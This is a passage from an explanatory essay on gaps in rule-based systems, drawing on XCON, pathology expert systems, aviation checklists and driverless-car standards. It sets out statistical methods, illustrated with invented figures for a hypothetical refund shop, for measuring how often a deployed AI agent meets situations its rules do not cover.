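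Digital continued to add products after 1980, and Polit reports that staff continually updated XCON to accommodate new options. If half of its 6,200 rules changed in a year, that was about 3,100 changes, or 12 every working day. The rulebook had been growing by about 1,000 rules a year, so at least two thirds of the changes must have revised or replaced existing rules.

No similar breakdown by cause exists for these later changes. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say the system was becoming harder to change. Digital was developing a new rule language to make maintenance easier. The company could evidently keep its rulebook useful, but after seven years the rulebook still needed patching. The model of a changing world predicts this when new products keep creating new kinds of situation.

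### One order in six

In late 1979, six experts checked the program's plans for Digital's 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, most of them in details finer than human planners normally worked out. Digital put the program into use and expected that it would soon plan at least 90% of orders correctly.

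From May to December 1980, however, staff sent in problem reports for about 40% of orders. An engineer investigated each report, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five groups:

- incorrect rules
- missing rules
- wrong information about a component
- errors in the order as someone had entered it
- complaints about plans that were actually correct

If each group accounted for a fifth of the reports, about 8% of orders exposed an incorrect rule and another 8% exposed a missing one, for a total of about one order in six. If each affected order had one such gap and each order took 1,000 steps, there would be about 1.6 gaps per 10,000 steps.

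This comes closer to a direct count of gaps than anything in the records of AI agents. A specialist at each plant checked the program's plans whether or not the program had run into difficulty, so the reports could include gaps that the program failed to detect. The estimate is still rough, because the specialists could overlook mistakes, some orders may have had several, and some incorrect rules may have been simple programming errors.

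The figures also show no improvement after the 1979 test. Wrong component information adds another 8%, which brings genuine faults in the program's rules and data to about 24% of orders, roughly the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50 orders. But the average order had become considerably more complex by then, so the program may have improved on orders of equal difficulty. McDermott thought it was still inexperienced because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

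McDermott expected the error rate to fall with experience but never to reach zero. He ends the article worrying that many of the program's supporters at Digital hadn't accepted that "R1 will always make mistakes".

### Adding each correction as an exception

*Ripple-down rules* are a method of adding corrections to an expert system without rewriting its existing rules. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, the method grew out of years spent maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. Its maintainers noticed that experts justify their judgements rather than explain how they reached them. With ripple-down rules, an expert therefore only has to say why a particular case should have received a different answer.

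Suppose a laboratory wants to add comments to blood tests for TSH, a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. It starts with one rule and adds three more as mistakes appear:

1. If TSH is high, write "suggests an underactive thyroid".
2. *Exception to rule 1:* if the patient takes thyroid hormone, write "the dose may be too low".
3. *Exception to rule 2:* if the patient started taking it less than six weeks ago, write "too early to judge the dose".
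4. *Another exception to rule 1, tried after rule 2:* if the patient is less than two days old, write "may be the normal rise after birth; repeat the test".

A patient who started treatment three weeks ago matches rules 1, 2 and 3, and receives the comment from rule 3. The program always uses the last matching rule on its path through the exceptions, so two rules can never give the same patient contradictory comments. Adding rule 3 can affect only cases that previously ended at rule 2, so the pathologist can check it against those cases and ignore the rest of the rulebook.

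The method doesn't prevent misfires, because an exception may be too broad. It can also be repetitive. If a faulty batch of test kits gave falsely high readings, the laboratory might have to add the same exception under all four rules.

### Two thousand rules for pathology reports

PEIRS was the first large system to use this method in routine work. It wrote comments on blood tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, and went into use with about 200 rules. As part of the normal working day, a staff pathologist checked its reports and added rules to correct them, without a programmer's help.

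The pathologist created more than 950 rules in nine months of operation, or about five per working day, and the total eventually reached about 2,000. As with XCON, these counts include both corrections of mistakes and extensions to new groups of tests, including thyroid tests and blood gas measurements. They therefore can't show whether corrections became rarer within any one group.

A laboratory report could cover any of about 200 measurements and usually contained no more than 20. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose 20 measurements from 200, even before considering their values or the patient's earlier results, so the number of possible reports was practically unlimited. But *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* points out that the vast majority of possible patterns may never occur. A rulebook can therefore cover nearly all of a laboratory's actual patients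 even if it covers almost none of the possible patterns.

The same paper warns that apparently complete systems still make stupid errors. One type, the "pregnant male syndrome", is named after a conclusion that anyone with common sense would reject. According to the paper, software that checks a rulebook for completeness is of little practical use, because experts are never asked about most of the patterns it would have to check.

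RippleDown, a later commercial product, sends unfamiliar cases to a person. According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017), an expert reviews every first-of-a-kind report before the laboratory releases it. The expert can then let the software release some or all identical reports automatically.

That safeguard doesn't depend on the software detecting uncertainty in its own answer, but it can miss a mistake that looks familiar. Before the laboratory added rule 4, a newborn's high TSH would have produced the usual comment about an underactive thyroid. If the software compares only the wording of reports, and the expert had already approved that wording for automatic release, the mistaken comment would go out unread.

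Beamtree (2023), the maker of RippleDown, reports on more than 7.5 million pathology reports that 12 laboratories processed between April and September 2011, using 185 separate rulebooks. The software released 85.4% without a manual check. People had to check the other 14.6%, about 1.1 million reports, or roughly 500 per laboratory per day.

The 14.6% escalation rate includes both reports with patterns that the system didn't recognise and reports that a pathologist had written a rule to send to a person. The second kind could account for nearly all the checks, in which case the rulebooks left few patterns uncovered. The figure also leaves out any wrong comments among the 6.4 million reports that the software released. It is a single average over six months, so it doesn't show whether coverage was still rising, and the 185 rulebooks were at different stages and could have had very different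 rates.

### When the checklist doesn't fit the emergency

Airline pilots also rely on rulebooks. When something fails in flight, they look up the relevant checklist. Manufacturers and airlines have revised these checklists for decades and often change them after an accident.

Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, researchers at NASA, studied emergencies that pilots had reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They found that crews handled textbook emergencies, which they had procedures for and had practised, much better than emergencies that didn't fit the textbook.

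The reports are voluntary and can't include accounts from crews who died, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often checklists fail. Pilots may be more likely to report a confusing emergency than one that a checklist quickly resolved. The system also offers some protection from penalties, so pilots who may have broken a rule have an extra reason to report.

In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all the hydraulic pressure that moved its control surfaces. The crew had no emergency procedure for this because the designers had considered it virtually impossible. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City.

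When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 over New York in 2009, the pilots had a checklist to follow. But it was written for engine failure at high altitude, where they would have had much more time to restart the engines. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet. About three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, the pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived, but they had completed only part of the checklist.

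Several failures at once can produce too many instructions. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst and damaged many other systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures the aircraft's computer displayed. They rejected an instruction to move fuel between tanks because they suspected that the damage had caused leaks. The instruction would have made sense after a single fault, but the crew had the expertise to see that it might be dangerous with so many systems damaged.

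### Stable and changing work

Pathology may seem a more stable domain than computer configuration, because Digital's computers changed and the human thyroid doesn't change from year to year. If so, gaps should have kept getting rarer in pathology but levelled off at Digital.

The records of XCON and RippleDown fit this prediction but can't confirm it. XCON's rule count and its rate of change are known, but not its error rate after 1980. RippleDown's figure covers one six-month period and doesn't separate unfamiliar patterns from deliberate checks. Laboratories introduce new tests and doctors prescribe new drugs, so pathology isn't completely stable either. Neither record shows coverage levelling off at a particular percentage or becoming complete. VEPA's coverage curves show a clearer trend, but they come only from a short experiment with known answers.

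Although XCON's domain kept changing, it was much narrower than that of an open refund desk. XCON received a list of parts from a catalogue, with eight to ten pieces of information about each. Digital decided when to introduce new components, so it could prepare the rules first. Many agents have neither advantage, so their rulebooks would probably be harder to complete than XCON's.

On the other hand, an agent might need fewer rules to do the same work, because a language model can sometimes generalise when no rule applies, whereas XCON moved on to the next part of the job.

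These older systems differ most from AI agents in who handles the cases the rules miss. Digital had specialists at its plants who already knew how to configure a computer, and had planned a support group of 12 people for the program's first year there. PEIRS had a pathologist who could recognise a wrong comment and correct it the same day. The Qantas aircraft happened to have five pilots in the cockpit. A company that replaces its refund staff with an agent may have nobody left who reads the ordinary refunds or would recognise one that looked wrong.

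## How a deployment could measure its own coverage gaps

The refund shop could measure its gaps by having people who know the work read a random sample of the agent's decisions, including refunds that look ordinary. The procedure has five steps, and all of the shop's figures are invented. The shop needs a complete log and a copy of every version of its rulebook, because reviewers can't judge whether the rules covered a case without knowing which rules were in force.

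### Step one: agree on what counts as a gap

The shop first has to fix its unit, which here is the decision point. It then writes a test for whether the rulebook anticipated the situation:

1. Which rule settles the case? If there isn't one, mark a silence.
2. Does another rule require something incompatible, with nothing to say which takes priority? If so, mark a conflict.
3. Would the manager responsible for the rule reject the result? If so, mark a misfire.

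Reviewers have to name the exact rule that covers a situation, so that they don't assume one exists. Catch-alls such as "if in doubt, ask" don't count. Reviewers also need enough context, because someone who saw one $190 lamp refund without the hotel's other orders would find nothing wrong with it.

Two people then review each case. They see the record up to the moment of decision, but not what the agent did, whether the customer complained or what the other reviewer decided. A reviewer who knew that the agent had escalated might look harder for a gap.

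Suppose two reviewers check 500 decision points. One marks 20 gaps and the other marks 22, with only 12 in common. They agree on 96% of cases, but two people marking cases at random at those rates would agree on 92%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.55 out of 1. Of the 30 cases that either reviewer marked, they agree on 12. The shop should report that figure, have the reviewers discuss the other 18 cases, and try a clearer test on new ones.

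The choice of test can greatly change the result. *One note in three* (2026) examines 565 notes by three AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write them up. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A gap rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it, and the shop can compare two months only if it used the same test for both.

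Finding and checking the errors in those notes cost about $530 in model calls, so AI reviewers might make large samples affordable. But the reviewers may overlook the same gaps as the agent, so people should also check some of the cases the reviewers left unmarked.

### Step two: sample the cases the agent didn't escalate

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 decisions in three months and escalates 4,000 of them. The shop reviews a random sample from each group.

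| | Decision points | Reviewed | Gaps found | Share | Estimated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 4,000 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 600 |
| Not escalated | 96,000 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 480 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,600** | **66** | **1.08%** | **1,080** |

The overall gap rate is the average of the rates for escalated and other cases, weighted by each group's share of all cases: 4% × 15% + 96% × 0.5% = 1.08%. Dividing the 66 gaps by the 1,600 reviews would give 4.1%, which is far too high because the shop reviewed a much larger fraction of the escalated cases, where gaps are more common, than of the rest.

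If the shop read only escalations, even all 4,000 of them, it would miss the 480 gaps in cases the agent handled without asking, which make up 44% of all gaps.

The estimate of 480 is based on only six gaps, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 180 to 1,050. The shop should therefore spend most of any extra reviewing time on cases the agent didn't escalate.

A pilot can show where extra reviews would help most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits an AI model's labels for LinkedIn records through a blind reading of both flagged and unflagged records. In one pilot of 350 records, the model's misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the results, so the next round of checks should go to unflagged records. In a simulation with random errors, false alarms caused most of the bias.

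### When reviewers find no gaps

Suppose the reviewers find no gaps in 300 randomly chosen decisions. If the true gap rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. So the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. The 96,000 decisions that the agent didn't escalate could still include as many as 960 gaps.

This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* reviews without a gap. The shop would need 3,000 reviews without a gap to get the limit down to 0.1%.

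*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to plan spot checks on whether researchers understand AI's work. If a quarter of checks would fail, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. At a gap rate of 0.5%, a deployment would need 919 reviews to have the same chance of finding at least one gap.

Both calculations assume that gaps occur independently. Suppose the 300 decisions came from 30 requests, ten from each, and a request with one gap tended to have gaps throughout. The shop would then have closer to 30 independent observations, and the limit would be about 10%. The shop can avoid overstating its certainty by sampling requests at random and calculating the uncertainty from the number of requests.

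A sample also describes only the period it came from. If the shop starts accepting a new payment method the next day, its 300 reviews won't cover refunds to that method.

### Step three: estimate what hasn't come up yet

The shop can also estimate how often its agent will meet a new kind of situation. It sorts 10,000 decision points into kinds and counts how many kinds appear exactly once. If 60 do, then by the *Good-Turing estimate* about 0.6% (60/10,000) of the next decision points should be of a kind not yet seen.

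Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but that Good later forgot the details.

To see why, the shop can set aside one of the 10,000 decision points at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once, which has a chance of 60 in 10,000. This estimates the missing mass from the earlier formula without the shop needing to know any of the probabilities.

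An existing rule may cover a new kind of situation, so not every new kind is a gap. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) uses a version of the estimate that counts only the kinds of interest. To apply it, the shop would review the 60 situations that appeared once. If 15 of them are gaps, about 0.15% of the next decision points should be gaps of a new kind. This figure leaves out gaps the shop has already seen but not fixed, such as closed cards.

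Bubeck and colleagues also prove a confidence bound that holds however common or rare each kind is. With 95% confidence, the true figure is at most the estimate plus

(1 + √2) × √(ln 80 / *n*).

With 10,000 decision points, the added margin is about 5.1 percentage points. The shop's estimate of 0.6% therefore has a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of about 5.7%. To shrink the margin to 0.6 points, the shop would need about 710,000 decision points, or 89 weeks of work at 8,000 a week. An older bound, which Chang and colleagues call useless in practice, gives a margin of 79 points for 10,000 decision points.

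An approximate interval is much narrower. If 20 more kinds appeared exactly twice, its margin is 1.96 × √(60 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or about 0.2 points, which gives a range of 0.4% to 0.8%. *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage* (Zhang and Zhang, 2009) gives the conditions under which this approximation becomes accurate as samples grow, and the power laws used earlier to model rare situations meet them. The approximate interval is more useful to the shop, as long as the shop's decision points are close to independent.

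### Testing software by counting rare paths

Software testers face the same problem when a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program random inputs, stops finding anything new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through a program's code as a species and borrows ecologists' methods for estimating how many species they have missed.

In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen below 1 in a million. Six more days of testing raised the estimated share of paths found only from 98% to 99.7%, though a tester might have thought many paths remained because the fuzzer had found its latest one just 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark.

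In Böhme's test, an estimate based on the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds. A team that reports how many weeks have passed since it last found a new gap could be misled in the same way.

Böhme also estimates the number of kinds still missing by dividing the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. For the shop, that is 60²/(2 × 20), or 90 kinds. Together they make up about 0.6% of decision points, so each would come up about once in 15,000 decision points on average. Such estimates tend to be too low, and a manager who tried to write rules for those 90 kinds in advance would still have to guess what they were.

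### How to group situations, and when new ones arrive together

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the shop groups situations. If every differently worded request is its own kind, nearly every kind appears only once and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "refund" and "other", the estimate is zero. Two situations can sensibly count as the same kind if one rule could settle both in the same way. The shop should choose its grouping before counting, then check how much the estimate changes with a finer and a coarser grouping.

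*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests an upper bound on unseen failures with more than one grouping, including one built by a language model. The bound stays valid however often a team checks it, whereas an ordinary bound can mislead a team that checks daily and stops testing when the number looks good. The paper's bound also held for the alternative grouping, but each grouping has its own true rate of unseen failures, so a valid bound doesn't show that the grouping is sensible.

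New kinds of situation also arrive together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program with a long branch that the fuzzer first enters on its 100th run. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate, which divides that number by the 100 runs, gives an impossible probability of 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, and since there are three, their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's.

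The shop could make the same estimate for requests. Suppose its 10,000 decision points came from 1,250 requests, and 35 of those requests contained a kind of situation that appeared in no other request. It should expect about 2.8% of future requests to contain a new kind.

Counting requests also prevents the opposite error. The hotel's lamps produced thirty decision points of the same kind, so counting decision points would make bulk returns look familiar, even though only one request involved a bulk return.

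Neither correction works if the tasks change. In Böhme's test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer uses what it finds to choose its next inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this *adaptive bias* and proposes estimators that allow for it. Customers also adapt. Once one discovers that the agent pays any claim under $200, others may start splitting larger claims.

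### Step four: estimate what everyone missed

Log reviews and customer complaints each miss some gaps. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are on neither. Suppose complaints reveal 40 gaps and a log review reveals 30, with 12 on both lists. The log review found 12 of the 40 gaps that customers complained about, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all gaps, there are about 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different gaps, so about 42 are on neither list.

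The same calculation suggested a total of 53 incidents from two overlapping repositories. Demographers and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate population sizes, according to *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar registries. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections, with two reviewers in place of the two lists. The result is very uncertain when the overlap is small. With 12 gaps in common, a standard approximation gives a range of about 65 to 129.

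The estimate can also be badly biased, because it assumes that gaps on the first list are no more likely than other gaps to appear on the second. Suppose there are really 200 gaps, and 50 are obvious because customers lost money.

| | Gaps | Found by complaints | Found by log review | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 36 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Quiet | 150 | 4 | 14 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **200** | **40** | **30** | **about 12** |

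The lists look the same as before, so the shop would still estimate 100 gaps, half the true number. The estimate can also be too high. If log reviewers skipped most cases that already had a complaint, the overlap might fall to 4 and the estimate would rise to 300.

Gaps that arrive together distort the estimate too. If the hotel's accountant had complained about all thirty lamp refunds and the log review had also found them, the lists would have 70 and 60 gaps, with 42 in common. The estimate would still be 100, even though the shop had found 30 more gaps. Counting the bulk return as one gap avoids this. The shop also has to decide when two entries describe the same gap, since looser matching increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

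The complaints are more useful for checking the reviewers. Suppose 15 decisions in the random sample from step two later led to complaints that exposed a gap, and the blind reviewers had marked 12 of them as gaps. The reviewers missed 20%, so the shop might raise its estimated gap rate from 1.08% to about 1.35%. That is probably still too low, because reviewers are more likely to notice a gap that upset a customer than one that pleased everyone.

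### Step five: freeze the rulebook and replay later months

To find out whether gaps shrink as it adds rules, the shop has to separate the effect of the new rules from changes in the work. It can keep an unchanged copy of January's rulebook and have reviewers judge later decision points against that version and the current one. Reviewers shouldn't know which version is which, because they might read newer rules into the old text.

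Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA in a similar way, by having each version of its rulebook decide new cases before VEPA learned the right answers. The shop's results over ten months might look like this:

| Month | Decision points | Current rules | Gap rate, January rules | Gap rate, current rules | Gaps under current rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32,000 | 40 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 352 |
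| April | 48,000 | 70 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 384 |
| July | 72,000 | 110 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 504 |
| October | 108,000 | 160 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 756 |

By October, January's rules alone would have left twice the share of work uncovered that they did at first. The patches removed about two thirds of those gaps, so they were worthwhile. But between July and October, fifty new rules only kept pace with the new work, and staff had more gaps to handle every month.

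The shop should plot the current gap rate against the total number of decision points since launch, with both on logarithmic scales. A straight line sloping down would mean the gap rate is still falling, as it does under the earlier power laws. A line that bends downwards would suggest the kinds of gap are running out. If the line levels off above zero, gaps are persisting. If the rate also stays flat when plotted against the number of rules, writing more rules of the same sort is unlikely to help.

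These plots need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, the shop would have to review about 4,700 random decision points in each period. Detecting the difference between April's 0.8% and July's 0.7% would take about 117,000 decision points from each month, more than the agent handled in either month.

The replay can also make the old rulebook look more complete than it was. If a new rule sends all business customers straight to a manager, their odd requests no longer appear in the agent's later log, so the replay doesn't test January's rules against them. The shop should therefore include those requests in the sample.

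An easier check uses only the gaps already on record. The shop draws random subsets of different sizes and counts the kinds of gap in each. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that this count grows logarithmically for language models, so that each tenfold increase in recorded failures adds about the same number of kinds. Under a power law, each tenfold increase would multiply the number of kinds by about 3.2 when *a* = 2 and by 6.3 when *a* = 1.25. According to the paper, published lists of errors give only final totals, and the curve within one deployment still needs to be measured.

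Random subsets don't show changes over time, so the shop should also count the kinds of situation in the order they arrived. If new kinds appear late in the record faster than the random subsets suggest, the work is probably changing.

### Forecasting rare mistakes from a small test

Some mistakes are too rare to appear in a sample of a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts them using the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful answer if it were repeated a thousand times.

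They estimate this probability, *p*, for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger deployment.

For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

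The shop could write 900 versions of a large claim split into small orders, run each version many times, and forecast how often the agent would pay without asking. But this method can only measure misfires that somebody has already thought of, such as split claims. The researchers also didn't test what happens when users' queries change. The forecast could also be off by a factor of ten, so a predicted rate of one wrong payment in 1,000 could mean one in 100.

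Repeated sampling becomes impractical for still rarer behaviours. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of directly generating realistic examples of a chosen rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat simply collecting real examples and training the model on them, but that approach is hardest to use when examples are scarce.

### Tracking surprises in driverless cars

ISO 21448, a safety standard for driverless cars, separates an "insufficiency of specification", meaning a gap in the requirements, from a "performance insufficiency", such as a sensor with limited range (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Engineers following the standard are expected to keep reducing unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard assumes engineers can make the specification complete enough before deployment.

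*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often a self-driving car meets something its designers didn't know they had to handle. Disengagements can supply the raw data, but someone must analyse each one and set aside ordinary design mistakes. Engineers also have to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm, or they will miss surprises and the rate will look lower than it is. If surprises occur every hour in testing, they will probably occur about that often after launch.

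A rising rate could mean that the car has become worse at handling unfamiliar situations or that its surroundings have changed. Replaying the same events through an older version of the software could help show which. Outsiders can't do this for robotaxis, because operators withhold even the rate of remote assistance.

Another standard, UL 4600, connects surprises to the *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe. According to Koopman (2021), it uses *safety performance indicators* to monitor whether the argument's claims still hold. The shop might claim that no customer receives more than $200 in a week without a manager's approval, and count every customer who does. The second refund for the hotel's lamps would trigger that indicator.
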